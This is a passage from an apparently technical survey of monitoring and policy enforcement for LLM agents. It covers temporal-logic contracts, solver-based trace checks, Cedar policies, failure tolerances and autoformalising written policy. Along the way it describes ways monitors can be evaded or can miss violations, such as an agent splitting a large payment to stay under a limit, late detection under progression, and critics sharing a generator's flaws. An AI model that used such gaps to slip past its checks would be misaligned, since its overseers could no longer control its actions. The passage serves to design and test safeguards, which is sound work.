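The corrected formula can also block legitimate payments. If the manager approves two payments in a row, the automaton is in the same state as after one approval, so it rejects the second payment. Neither formula ties the approval to an amount or a payee. If the manager approves $12,000 for a printing firm and the agent pays $90,000 to someone else, both formulas accept the payment, because `approve` is either true or false.

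### Prohibitions and duties

The payment rule is a prohibition, so once a trace contains an unapproved payment, nothing later in the session can repair the violation.

A duty to confirm every large payment to the customer works differently:

G(pay → F confirm)

The duty to send the confirmation stays open until the agent sends it or the session ends, because the agent could still send it at the next step, however long it has delayed. A monitor therefore has to distinguish a formula that is currently false from one that can no longer become true.

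Developers can make the duty easier to enforce by setting a deadline. Under G(pay → X confirm), the agent's next action after a large payment has to be the confirmation, so ContrAgent would prompt the agent to send the confirmation and reject any other action. But if a second rule requires the agent to update the ledger as its next action after a payment, no session with a large payment can satisfy both rules. The deadline should therefore allow enough steps for the agent's other duties.

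### Contracts in ContrAgent

ContrAgent, the monitor by Xiao and colleagues, builds its formulas from a fixed list of predicates. These include whether the agent called a tool, what the arguments and results were, and how many calls it has made. A language model may draft the formulas, but ContrAgent evaluates the predicates without any model. In ContrAgent, `pay` becomes Call(pay) together with Num(pay, amount) > 10000.

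Checking for approval takes more care because Call(request_approval) is true as soon as the agent calls the approval tool, even if the manager declines. The contract should instead use OutHas, which compares a tool's result with a text pattern. The pattern has to match the whole answer, since "not approved" contains the word "approved".

ContrAgent's grammar has no "previous" or "since", but its other operators can express the corrected rule. Let N stand for the faulty formula, (¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay. The rule is then that N holds at the start and again from the step after each large payment:

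N ∧ G(pay → ¬X¬N)

The expression ¬X¬N means "if there is a next step, N holds there". The simpler X N requires a next step, so a session that ended with a properly approved payment would break the rule.

ContrAgent can also tie a payment to its approval. Its Match predicate compares a field of the call with a stored value, such as the payee or amount of the latest approval. The surrounding software has to store these values, and a second approval would overwrite the values from the first. The implementation also adds a predicate, absent from the formal model, that measures the time since an event. It could make an approval expire after an hour.

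Each predicate in the list compares one quantity with a constant, so a contract can't require at least as many approvals as payments. The list includes a running total of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, but no running total of payments, so a contract can't directly express a daily spending limit, another rule that Alamdari and colleagues suggest. Without such a limit, an agent can split a $12,000 payment into two payments of $6,000 and comply with the $10,000 rule, whichever of these languages the rule is written in.

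ContrAgent gives a contract one of three verdicts: IDLE if the assumption has permanently failed, FAIL if only the guarantee has, and ACTIVE if neither has. A session can be ACTIVE while the agent still has a duty to fulfil, so this verdict doesn't mean that the agent has done all it should.

Like the hospital's identity check, the payment contract needs no assumption, because the agent can always refrain from paying.

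ContrAgent stores the part of the formula that the rest of the session still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each step, instead of building the whole automaton. Alamdari and colleagues use the same technique, known as progression. They point out that developers can add or remove rules without rebuilding an automaton, and can put the remaining formula in the agent's prompt as a reminder.

But progression can detect a violation late, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a contract requires a confirmation after every large payment and forbids confirmations once the customer's account is closed. If the agent makes a large payment and closes the account before confirming, it can no longer comply. A full automaton would reach its broken state at the closure, so the monitor could block the closure. Progression leaves the formula "eventually confirm, and never confirm", which may not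 simplify to "false" until the session ends, when it is too late to block the closure.

### Checking the whole trace with a solver

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an SMT solver to check each rule against the recorded trace. It turns every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a status of success or failure. Its policy language has six forms for common rules, which forbid a step, require one step before another, require a later response, require that response within a set number of events, require an issue to be settled by the end of the run, or forbid a step until another has intervened.

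A rule can also tie two steps to the same value. Suppose approvals and payments both carry a request number:

prec(pay ∧ request = x, approve ∧ request = x)

This rule requires every large payment to have an earlier approval with the same request number. If the manager approves request 41 and the agent tries to make payments for requests 41 and 42, VIGIL derives a condition for each event. For the second payment, the condition is that an earlier event approved request 42. VIGIL treats any event missing from the trace as not having happened. The solver therefore finds that the condition contradicts the trace and identifies the event responsible, and VIGIL blocks the payment before it takes effect. When the run ends, VIGIL checks any duties that are still open.

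The rule still allows two payments for request 41. A second rule, until(pay, approve, pay), forbids another large payment until the manager gives a new approval. That prevents the double payment, but it also blocks the second of two payments that the manager approved together. It would be simpler for the payment service to refuse a request number it has already used.

A request number is also safer than separate rules for the payee and the amount. Suppose the manager approves $12,000 for a printing firm and $15,000 for a landlord. A $15,000 payment to the printing firm would satisfy both rules, because one approval matches the payee and the other matches the amount. With a request number, the payment service can look up the approved payee and amount together.

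VIGIL's published patterns can match text or test whether a value belongs to a set, but they can't test whether one number is greater than another. A rule about payments above $10,000 would have to list each amount above $10,000 that appears in the run. Li and colleagues suggest saving translated policies for reuse, but that would be risky for this rule because the saved list wouldn't include new amounts. The payment tool could avoid the problem by adding a field that marks each payment as large or small.

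Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with AgentSpec on 152 agent runs, of which 72 broke a policy. VIGIL caught 69 of the violations and raised 8 false alarms, while AgentSpec caught 34 and raised 12. Many of these violations depended on earlier steps or on which file or value a call used. Without the component that identifies each call's arguments, VIGIL caught 63.9% of the violations instead of 95.8%. The gap between the two systems was much smaller on AgentDojo, a benchmark where most violations are visible in a single call: VIGIL caught 298 violations and AgentSpec caught 290. VIGIL's developers ran the comparison and selected and labelled the 152 runs themselves. Still, the result fits the design of the two languages, since AgentSpec's main weakness is rules about earlier steps.

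VIGIL's mistakes had two main sources. It missed a violation when a script created an archive and deleted the original file, because neither action appeared as a separate tool call. It also wrongly flagged a change to one calendar event, because the language model that translates policies had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes. The solver's checks averaged 0.27 seconds per run, but the translation brought the total to 4.38 seconds. ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call in one of its tests, though on different tasks and hardware.

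Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), also translates rules about order into formulas for a solver. It runs the solver while the language model is generating its output, and makes the model back up and try again if the output would break a rule. VIGIL and ContrAgent wait until a call is complete before blocking it. Xiao and colleagues say that Agent-C relies on control over the model's individual tokens, which a company that rents a model usually lacks, although the Agent-C preprint also reports results for closed commercial models. In the preprint's tests, agents followed the rules 100% of the time with Agent-C and 82.27% of the time with AgentSpec. A perfect score is to be expected when a system is scored on the same rules it enforces, and it doesn't show that the rules express what their writers intended.

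### Which language to use

For the payment rule alone, AgentSpec's confirmation at the moment of payment is the simplest solution, provided the right person can give it. If managers approve payments in advance, temporal logic can ensure that each approval counts only once. The payment service should still compare the amount and payee with the approved request, since it already needs both to make the payment. Cedar works well for rules about who may use which tool and up to what amount. Developers can run it alongside a temporal monitor, because either can block a call without the other.

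The people who approve a rule also need to understand it. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, reviewed 46 studies from 2017 or earlier and found no agreement on a common language for laws or business processes. Most of the studies did not consider users from compliance departments, such as legal specialists. Cutler and colleagues judge Cedar at least as readable as two competing languages, but call this judgement subjective.

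ContrAgent translates each formula back into English for review. This may not expose the error in the payment rule, because "no large payment until approval" sounds much like the original requirement. A finance manager is more likely to notice the error if the developers show her the three-step trace and tell her the contract accepts it.

The table compares the four languages. In all of them, authors must write exceptions into the rule itself. Some languages built for law, covered in a later section, instead let a specific rule override a general one.

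| | Cedar | AgentSpec | ContrAgent | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Request details and stored data | Predicates that developers code | Fixed list of predicates | Arguments, output and status of each call |
| Order of steps | Only through a value from outside | Only through a coded predicate | Yes | Yes, and can tie two steps to one value |
| Future duties | No | Partly: a rule can run an action when the agent finishes | Yes | Yes |
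| Arithmetic | Comparison, addition, subtraction, multiplication by a constant | Only in coded predicates | Comparison of one quantity with a constant | None in the published patterns |
| Exceptions | In the policy's condition | As another predicate in the check | Inside the formula | Inside the statement |
| What developers can prove about a set of rules | Whether two sets allow the same requests, and whether a given kind of request can ever succeed | Little, because the predicates are ordinary code | Whether all the rules can hold together, and if not, which ones conflict | Little in advance, because each solver query concerns one run |
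| Likely readers | Security engineers, and compliance staff with some help | Most people for the outline, programmers for the predicates | People with training in logic | Engineers who have learned the six forms |

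## Stating how often a rule may fail

A monitor can hold back every payment that lacks an approval, but it is less reliable at enforcing a rule such as "never predict the outcome of a case to a client", because the model can phrase a prediction in many ways and a labeller will miss some. A law firm that wants its assistant to answer clients directly can therefore honestly promise only a rate, for example that at least 99 sessions in 100 will contain no prediction.

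Small failure rates add up over a long session. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, it completes 100 of them without a violation only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the system repairs 95% of violations, each step has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of an unrepaired violation, so at least 95% of these sessions end without one. Sessions with repaired violations count as successes in the second figure but not in the first. Counting them as successes is reasonable if the repair changes a draft before the client sees it, but less so if the client has already acted on the first version.

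### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj's framework, Agent Behavioral Contracts, writes such tolerances into the contract, which has four parts:

- Preconditions must hold before the session starts.
- Invariants concern the state of the session at every step, for instance that no answer contains personal data.
- Governance rules concern the agent's actions, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools.
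- Recovery assigns corrective actions to broken soft rules, such as asking the model to rewrite its answer. If the contract defines no action for a case, the monitor reports this and leaves the case to a person.

Invariants and governance rules can each be hard or soft. An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if both of these statements are true:

1. With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule at any step of the session.
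2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, that share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

In a contract with ten soft rules, δ = 0.1 and k = 2, an agent that breaks one rule still keeps 90% of them, so it never has to repair the violation. If it breaks two, it has two steps to get back to keeping nine. With only five soft rules, the same δ allows no violations, because a single one lowers the share of rules kept to 80%. Every soft rule also counts equally, so the one the agent breaks all session could be the rule about mentioning fees. And since the share only has to recover briefly, the agent could break two of the ten rules on two turns out of every three.

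Hard rules also have an allowed failure rate, because p applies to them. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses and gives the same figure as an example for privacy rules. At 0.99, a hospital with 1,000 sessions a day could have ten privacy breaches a day without breaking its contract.

Developers write these contracts in ContractSpec, a format based on YAML, a common notation for configuration files. This example follows Bhardwaj's outline, with illustrative operator names:

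```
kind: agent
name: client-adviser
invariants:
  hard:
    - name: no-personal-data
      check: {field: output.pii_detected, equals: false}
  soft:
    - name: professional-tone
      check: {field: output.tone_score, at_least: 0.7}
      recovery: rewrite-answer
satisfaction: {p: 0.99, delta: 0.1, k: 2}
```

ContractSpec only compares values. Another program has to read the answer and set `pii_detected` and `tone_score`, and the two programs have to agree on where those values are. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an earlier version of the paper's software in which they disagreed. A rule about `pii_detected` worked during enforcement but always evaluated as false during measurement, so one contract produced two different compliance rates.

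The first paper, from February 2026, had a single author and a pending patent, and it withheld some formulas and most details of the software. The August follow-up gives the formulas in full and says the patent claim has been withdrawn. The software, AgentAssert, is now open source and available from the Python Package Index as *agentassert-abc*.

### The drift bound

The framework also tracks "drift", a score from 0 to 1. By default, 60% of the score is the weighted share of rules that the agent is breaking. The other 40% measures how far its recent mix of actions departs from the mix in well-behaved reference sessions. Bhardwaj models drift with this equation:

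dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which drift builds up, γ is the strength of the correction, and the last term is random noise of size σ. The correction is proportional to the drift, so average drift settles at D* = α/γ, where buildup and correction are equal.

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25 per turn, D* is 0.2. The agent gains 0.05 of drift per turn, so drift grows when it is at 0.1, where the agent loses 0.025 per turn, and shrinks when it is at 0.3, where the agent loses 0.075. If the agent starts at zero, its average drift after t turns is 0.2 × (1 − e^(−0.25t)), which is 0.13 after 4 turns and 0.19 after 12. If σ is 0.05, the theorem also implies that the long-run chance of finding drift above 0.4 at any given moment is at most 1.8%.

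If an agent's mix of actions matches the reference and all rules have equal weight, a drift of 0.2 means it is breaking a third of the rules, some of which may be hard rules. The bound therefore gives no information about p. Bhardwaj also notes that average drift stays below 1 if γ is greater than α, but drift can't exceed 1 anyway.

The derivation assumes that α, γ and σ stay constant and that the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from moment to moment. If a user turns hostile at turn nine, α, γ and σ probably don't stay constant. Bhardwaj tested the prediction on four models in 12-turn sessions. Under the equation, drift that starts low should rise quickly and then level off. GPT-5.2's drift instead stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other models also drifted more in the second half. Bhardwaj takes this as confirmation because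 drift stayed below an alert threshold, but drift was still rising when the sessions ended, so the test doesn't show where it would settle.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. When Bhardwaj switched off recovery, which is supposed to supply γ, average drift should have risen, but it stayed the same to three decimal places in all four models. A buyer should therefore give α/γ little weight unless the supplier has estimated both numbers from the agent's own sessions and checked the prediction against new sessions.

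### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj's benchmark, AgentContract-Bench, has 200 scenarios, including 20 each for healthcare triage and financial advice. Each scenario has a synthetic trace of five to eight steps and a list of the violations that the program, AgentAssert, should find. The traces already contain values such as `pii_detected: true`. AgentAssert found all the listed violations. This shows that it applies its own rules correctly, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, but not that anything can detect personal data in a real answer.

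The live tests consisted of 1,980 sessions: 420 in the main comparison, 240 longer ones, 720 with hostile prompts and 600 with parts of the contract removed. All used the same financial adviser contract and ten tasks, and the language model GPT-4o-mini judged compliance. In the main comparison, seven models kept 88% to 100% of the hard rules.

That range is the average share of hard rules kept, whereas p is the probability that a whole session has no hard violation. An agent that failed one of 36 hard checks in every session would score 97%, but its p would be zero. Mistral Large 3, the model at 88%, averaged 4.23 hard violations per six-turn session. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95% and averaged 1.93. AgentAssert logged these violations without blocking them, so the experiment doesn't test how well it can prevent them. Without the contract, Mistral scored 84% and Claude scored 91%, so having it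 helped both somewhat. The other five models showed no significant difference.

The paper's main claim is that agents with a contract "detect" 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without one miss. The agents without a contract had no detector, so they could not have reported any. Bhardwaj and his co-authors concede in the follow-up paper that the baseline finds almost none "by construction".

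Bhardwaj also ran the same evaluator on the recorded sessions that had no contract, and it found only 0 to 0.3 soft violations per session. If the contract had only revealed violations that were already there, the evaluator should have found similar numbers in both groups. The contract may have made the agents behave worse, or the two groups may have been measured differently. GPT-5.2 had 6.07 violations in six turns and a soft score of 83%, as we would expect if one of six soft rules failed on nearly every turn. A fault in how the software checked that rule could produce this pattern, but the published averages aren't enough to tell whether it did.

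### How many sessions a buyer needs

A supplier might claim that its assistant follows a rule in 99.9% of sessions. If the true rate were exactly 99.9%, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent sessions would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 2,995. A buyer who wants 95% confidence in this claim therefore needs about 3,000 sessions without a violation, or more sessions if one occurs.

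| Compliance to support | Sessions needed with no violation | Sessions needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

In the main comparison, GPT-5.2 had 30 contracted sessions without a hard violation. By the same arithmetic, that supports a p of only about 0.905, well short of 0.99. Song suggests up to five trials per test case for hard rules, but five clean trials support a p of only 0.55 for that case.

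The calculation also assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble real use. Running ten scripts 300 times each produces 3,000 sessions, but they mostly provide evidence about those ten scripts. In Bhardwaj's tests, the stricter of two content filters on Microsoft's Azure platform blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate sessions, partly because the contract text contained words such as "prohibited". His results come from the looser filter, so they may not apply to a company that uses the stricter one. A new model version also requires new tests.

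The detector also needs testing, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) makes the same argument about hand-written checks on an agent's work. If the detector catches only half of all violations, 3,000 sessions with no detected violations support 99.8% compliance instead of 99.9%.

Suppliers can also mislead themselves by checking results as they come in and stopping when the results look good. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a test that remains valid however often someone checks. It works like a series of bets that the agent's compliance is above a target p₀. The balance starts at 1, and each session multiplies it by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a compliant session and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If true compliance is no higher than p₀, the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a supplier can claim success once it does.

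For a target of 99.9%, the largest bets bring the stake to 20 after about 3,000 clean sessions, but a single violation wipes out nearly all of it. With λ = 0.5, the supplier needs about 6,000 clean sessions to reach 20, and each violation adds roughly 1,400 to that number.

### Stages that fail together

Many applications pass work through several agents. If three agents each comply in 95% of sessions and fail independently, all three comply in about 86% of sessions (0.95³). Agents often don't fail independently, because they may share a model or a faulty data source, or one agent's mistake may cause the next to fail.

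Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail together in 18,000 runs on retail and financial tasks, scored by program code. In the 6,000 runs where both agents used the same model, one failed 39% of the time and the other 37%. Both failed in 36% of these runs, compared with the 15% expected if their failures were independent. When the second agent used a different model, the association was weaker but still strong, and whether that model came from another company made no consistent difference. The models were mid-sized, and the ones substituted for the second agent also differed in ability, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems.

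Shared failures help chains and hurt checkers. A chain succeeds only if every stage does, so it succeeds more often when its stages fail in the same sessions. In the same-model runs, both agents succeeded together 60% of the time, while multiplying their success rates would have predicted 38%. If three stages each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying gives 86%. The true rate can't be lower than 85%, even if no two stages ever fail in the same session, so the estimate is at most about one percentage point too high.

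Adding a checker can reduce the failure rate. Suppose one agent writes a letter to a patient and fails in 5% of sessions, and a second agent that should catch the mistake also fails in 5%. If the failures are independent, a bad letter gets through in 0.25% of sessions. If the two agents always fail together, it gets through in 5%, and the checker adds nothing. A buyer should therefore ask how often both fail on the same cases, especially if they use the same model.

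### Rules that should have no tolerance

A permitted failure rate makes little sense for a serious rule that a monitor can enforce every time. In medicine, for example, an AI assistant should never order a drug without reading the allergy list. A law firm's assistant should never send the other side a document without a lawyer's release, and a bank's should never make a large payment without approval. The harm is difficult to undo, while blocking the action usually only delays it. For these rules the monitor should also block the action when it can't complete its check, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call failing closed. They record such cases as "unevaluated" so that the cases don't count as compliance.

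Breaking a rule about text can be just as serious, such as when an assistant tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner or tells a customer that an investment can't lose money. If an organisation can't accept even one such message, it should limit the assistant to fixed replies or have a professional approve its messages before they are sent. Tolerances suit rules about tone, length or format, where someone can fix a failure before it does harm.

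An engineer might reply that every real system has a failure rate, whether or not the contract states one. The monitor can crash, the records service can return the wrong patient's list, and a lawyer can approve a document without reading it. Calling a rule absolute does not prevent these failures and may discourage people from measuring how often the rule fails.

This is a good reason to measure how often the rule fails, but not to permit failures. Suppose an assistant reveals a patient's HIV status to a stranger once in 2,000 sessions. If the contract permits failure in 0.1% of sessions, the supplier can say it kept its promise, whereas a contract that permits none makes the supplier answer for the disclosure, even though everyone knew it could happen. The contract can forbid all such disclosures while the supplier separately reports how often they occur in tests.

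An average rate can also hide which patients the failures affect. Suppose that one session in 1,000 concerns a patient who shares a name and birth date with someone else, and that the assistant confuses the two every time. It complies in 99.9% of sessions but fails every one of those patients. To support a claim of 99.9% compliance for them, the hospital would need about 3,000 sessions of that kind without a failure. It would take about three million ordinary sessions to include that many, so the hospital would have to simulate most of them.

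## Turning written policy into formal rules

A monitor enforces whatever rule it receives, so a mistake in translating the policy document affects every session. Many of these mistakes come less from faulty logic than from words that its writers left undefined because their colleagues already knew what the words meant.

### The steps of a translation

Suppose a hospital lets an assistant send discharge summaries to family doctors when a member of staff asks for it. The policy has four sentences:

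1. A discharge summary tells the family doctor what happened in hospital.
2. Ward doctors may send a patient's summary.
3. The pharmacist may also send it.
4. No summary may go out while test results are outstanding.

The translator starts with the vocabulary, which lists the people, actions, records and facts that the rules can mention. "Ward doctor" could mean anyone with that job title or only a doctor on the patient's ward. If the vocabulary contains only the job title, the rules will let a doctor from any ward send any patient's summary. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in an app through which a musician shares an album with her band. If the vocabulary has only a role called "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check can detect the error.

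Next, the translator numbers the sentences and notes which rule each one produces. Sentence 1 produces none, and the translator should note this too. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether the sentence needs no rule or the translator overlooked it.

The translator then has to choose between possible readings. "Also" in sentence 3 probably means that a pharmacist can send the summary without being a ward doctor, but it could mean that only a ward doctor who is also the pharmacist can send it. The policy doesn't mention nurses, so Cedar would deny a nurse's request, while ContrAgent, which blocks only what breaks a rule, would let it through. To avoid settling the question by accident, the translator should ask the policy's owner whether the list of permitted staff is complete.

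Only then does the translator write the rules. In this Cedar version, the principal is the member of staff for whom the assistant acts:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"SendSummary", resource)
when { resource.patient.ward.doctors.contains(principal) };

permit(principal, action == Action::"SendSummary", resource)
when { principal.isPharmacist };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"SendSummary", resource)
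when { resource.patient.hasOutstandingTests };
```

Somebody who hasn't seen the policy should translate the rules back into plain language, since anyone who has seen it may repeat its wording. The result might read, "A doctor on the patient's ward can send the summary, and so can any pharmacist, but nobody can while a test result is outstanding." The policy says "the pharmacist", not "any pharmacist", so the person who wrote the formal rules should ask which is meant.

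A language model can also write a second policy from the plain-language version, and a solver can compare it with the first. Vatsa and colleagues cite an earlier test of this method, in which the policies matched 45.8% of the time for ordinary models and 93.7% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. But a match shows only that the plain-language version describes the rules accurately. If the rules misstate the hospital's policy, the description will contain the same error.

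Finally, the policy's owner, here the ward manager, reviews the result with the help of example requests:

| Request to send a summary | Answer | Reading behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| From a doctor on the patient's ward, with all results in | Allowed | Sentence 2 applies |
| From a doctor on another ward who is covering the night shift | Denied | A "ward doctor" works on this patient's ward |
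| From a pharmacist who has never dealt with the patient | Allowed | "The pharmacist" means any pharmacist |
| From a pharmacist, with one result outstanding | Denied | Sentence 4 applies to everyone |
| From a nurse, with all results in | Denied | The list of permitted staff is complete |

The manager may well object to the second row if one doctor covers three wards at night.

### When people translate the same law separately

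People can interpret even a numerical law in different ways. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay and three colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program to issue speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

A speed limit alone doesn't define when one offence ends and the next begins. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and the car exceeds the limit for 40 seconds, slows down for two, and then exceeds it for another 30. A program could issue one ticket for the trip, two for the separate stretches, or 70 for the readings. It could also issue none if its programmer allowed a small margin above the limit. In the experiment, results varied less among the group of programmers who worked from a specification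 that had passed legal review, but they still differed.

Legal training doesn't remove the problem either. Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley had legally trained people separately encode the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. Their first paper, from 2021, reports that the encoded rules were much more similar when the coders agreed on the key terms beforehand. *Encoding Legislation*, from 2023, reports that checking the rules against the conventions of the coding language also made them more similar. The coders still ran into sentences whose grammar allowed two readings, and provisions whose meaning depended on other provisions or other texts. Legal research can settle many of these questions, but some depend on facts that nobody can know until a case arises.

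Coders who agree on a vocabulary can all make the same mistakes. If everyone in the hospital example starts by treating "ward doctor" as a job title, their rules will match but be wrong. Witt and her co-authors therefore separate checking the code from what they call legal alignment, which brings the encoded rule closer to what courts would take the statute to mean.

A hospital could still make use of disagreements between translators by having two people separately translate the most important policy sentences into formal rules. Cedar's solver could then look for a request that one version allows and the other denies. If it finds one, such as a request from a doctor on the night shift, the translators can ask the ward manager whether the policy should allow it.

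### Generators and critics

Autoformalisation hands the drafting to a language model, often with a critic that checks each draft. In the system by Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company Sondera, the model Gemini 3 Pro drafts Cedar policies from the agent's instructions, tool definitions and policy documents. A "hard critic" made of ordinary software then checks the draft and returns any errors to the generator, which can retry up to three times. It looks for four kinds of fault:

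- Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.
- Schema errors, such as a rule that mentions `patient.wardDoctors` when the vocabulary contains only `patient.ward.doctors`.
- Contradictions. For example, one rule might permit sending a summary only while tests are outstanding, while another forbids it during that time, so nobody could ever send one.
- Vacuous rules, such as a ban whose condition can never be true.

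A program can find all of these errors without information about the hospital's intentions. But if the generator omits sentence 4 and writes only the two permissions, the hard critic would still accept the draft. The draft has correct syntax, uses the right names and contains no contradiction, and each rule allows some requests but not others. The assistant could then send summaries with test results missing.

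Detecting that omission requires comparing the rules with the document. Mondl and colleagues use a "soft critic" for this, a two-stage check by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It may make the same mistakes as the generator, especially since both models belong to the same family. The preprint is also unclear about whether the soft critic can stop a bad policy. According to a diagram's caption, a draft must pass both critics, but in the main text the process ends once the draft reaches a quality threshold in the hard critic's check. The evaluation counts how many recorded clinical sessions the translated rules blocked, but does not report how often the soft critic correctly judges a rule's meaning.

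### Fixing the target first

AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, determines what a policy must allow before a model writes the policy. A model first breaks the document into small conditions, each linked to its source sentence. For the hospital, these would be "is a doctor on the patient's ward", "is a pharmacist" and "has no outstanding tests". Software checks each condition, for instance that it allows some requests but not all. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, then reads the condition in plain English next to its source sentence and approves or rejects the condition. If the document doesn't make clear whether a list is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to decide.

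AutoCedar combines the approved conditions into a target made of floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling limits what it may allow. Let L be the set of requests in at least one floor, U the set that every ceiling allows, and P the set that the finished policy allows. For each action that the document covers, the policy must satisfy

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The hospital's target has two floors. When no tests are outstanding, the policy must allow requests from doctors on the patient's ward and requests from pharmacists. If the list of permitted staff is complete, the ceiling is exactly these requests, so L = U and the policy must refuse nurses. If the list is open, the only ceiling comes from sentence 4, and the policy may allow or refuse a nurse when no tests are outstanding.

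A model then writes the policy, and Cedar's solver compares it with the target. To demonstrate this on the album example, Vatsa and colleagues deleted a rule against downloading embargoed tracks. The solver found that the policy wrongly allowed a request by the producer to download such a track. AutoCedar then produced feedback for the model, containing the request and an instruction to tighten the policy.

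Because the target stays fixed during this process, the model can't pass by weakening the check. It also learns whether to make the policy stricter or looser. Vatsa and colleagues measured the effect on 100 tasks that came with ready-made targets, using the model GPT-5.5:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average failed checks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Description and vocabulary, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
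| The target as well, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Unprocessed solver feedback, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's feedback, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

Seeing the target didn't help the model solve more tasks in one attempt, but its failed policies came much closer. These tasks test only whether a model can satisfy a given target, which may itself be a wrong reading of the document. Vatsa and colleagues point out that, for the targets AutoCedar computes, the floors joined together already form a policy that satisfies the target, so this last stage isn't strictly necessary. Whether the policy is right therefore depends mostly on the approved conditions and how AutoCedar groups them.

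### How accurate AutoCedar's policies are

To test the whole translation, Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases from 43 application areas, each with a written requirement and a reference policy. AutoCedar and direct generation both used GPT-6-Luna and received the correct vocabulary. A policy counted as correct only if it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. AutoCedar succeeded in 178 cases (89.0%), and direct generation in 132 (66.0%).

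Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish. The other 19 failures had all passed AutoCedar's own verification, so about one in ten of its verified policies was wrong. The target itself was wrong in all 19, and in 17 of them it required the policy to allow requests that the reference policy denies, which is usually the more dangerous mistake in access control.

The result could be worse for an ordinary hospital policy. A language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that this made the requirements more explicit than real documents.

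The researchers also tested AutoCedar and direct generation on three existing collections of requirements, for a healthcare system, a university course registration system and a conference management system. Here each method had to create its own vocabulary. They derived 316 requests with known answers from other researchers' annotations of the documents, then checked whether each vocabulary could express the requests and whether each policy gave the correct answers.

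| Documents | Requests | Direct generation: expressible | Direct generation: correct | AutoCedar: expressible | AutoCedar: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 208 | 189 | 51 | 181 | 179 |
| Education | 67 | 47 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| Conference management | 41 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Total | 316 | 253 | 109 | 270 | 268 |

AutoCedar decided only two of the expressible requests incorrectly, but its vocabulary couldn't express 46 others, partly because some of the documents described workflows or contained inconsistencies. In healthcare, direct generation could express more requests than AutoCedar because it used a vocabulary of generic records and broad actions. But that vocabulary left out distinctions the rules needed, and direct generation decided 138 of the 189 healthcare requests incorrectly.

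In a separate study, 14 people compared excerpts from the two systems' policies and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The study measured only preference, and Vatsa and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. Small conditions should be easier to check than a whole policy, but a busy ward manager might still approve 40 of them without noticing that one was wrong.

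If a reviewer finds a mistake, the links to the source make it easier to correct. Suppose the ward manager decides that sentence 3 covers only the pharmacist assigned to the patient's ward. AutoCedar would send that sentence back for a new condition, keep the other approvals, and check a new policy against the revised target.

### AWS's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a language model's answers with a formal version of a customer's policy. As AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* explains, the service translates a source document into logical rules and a list of variables with their types, which the customer then reviews. The document can be up to about 100 pages long. Customers have been able to compare each generated rule with the original text since February 2026, according to AWS's *Automated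 Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026).

In an example from AWS, a rule requires additional approval for financial trades that meet two conditions. A $2 million trade for a "tier-1" client doesn't meet one of them, so it needs no additional approval. If an assistant told a trader that this trade needed additional approval, the service could find the contradiction, but it would first have to translate the assistant's answer into logic. A typical check therefore depends on two translations, one of the policy and one of the answer.

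At the service's general release, AWS claimed "up to 99% verification accuracy". The February announcement instead refers to accuracy at detecting correct responses from language models, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the claim to "unambiguous translations from natural language to formal logic". The figure therefore measures how well the service checks answers under favourable conditions, not how often it correctly translates a hospital's policy, where much of the difficulty comes from ambiguous sentences.

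Even if the 99% figure measures how accurately the service checks answers, it doesn't show how many wrong answers get through. If an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the service judges 990 correctly, all ten of its mistakes could be wrong answers that it accepted. A fifth of the wrong answers would then reach users. A buyer should ask for that share separately.

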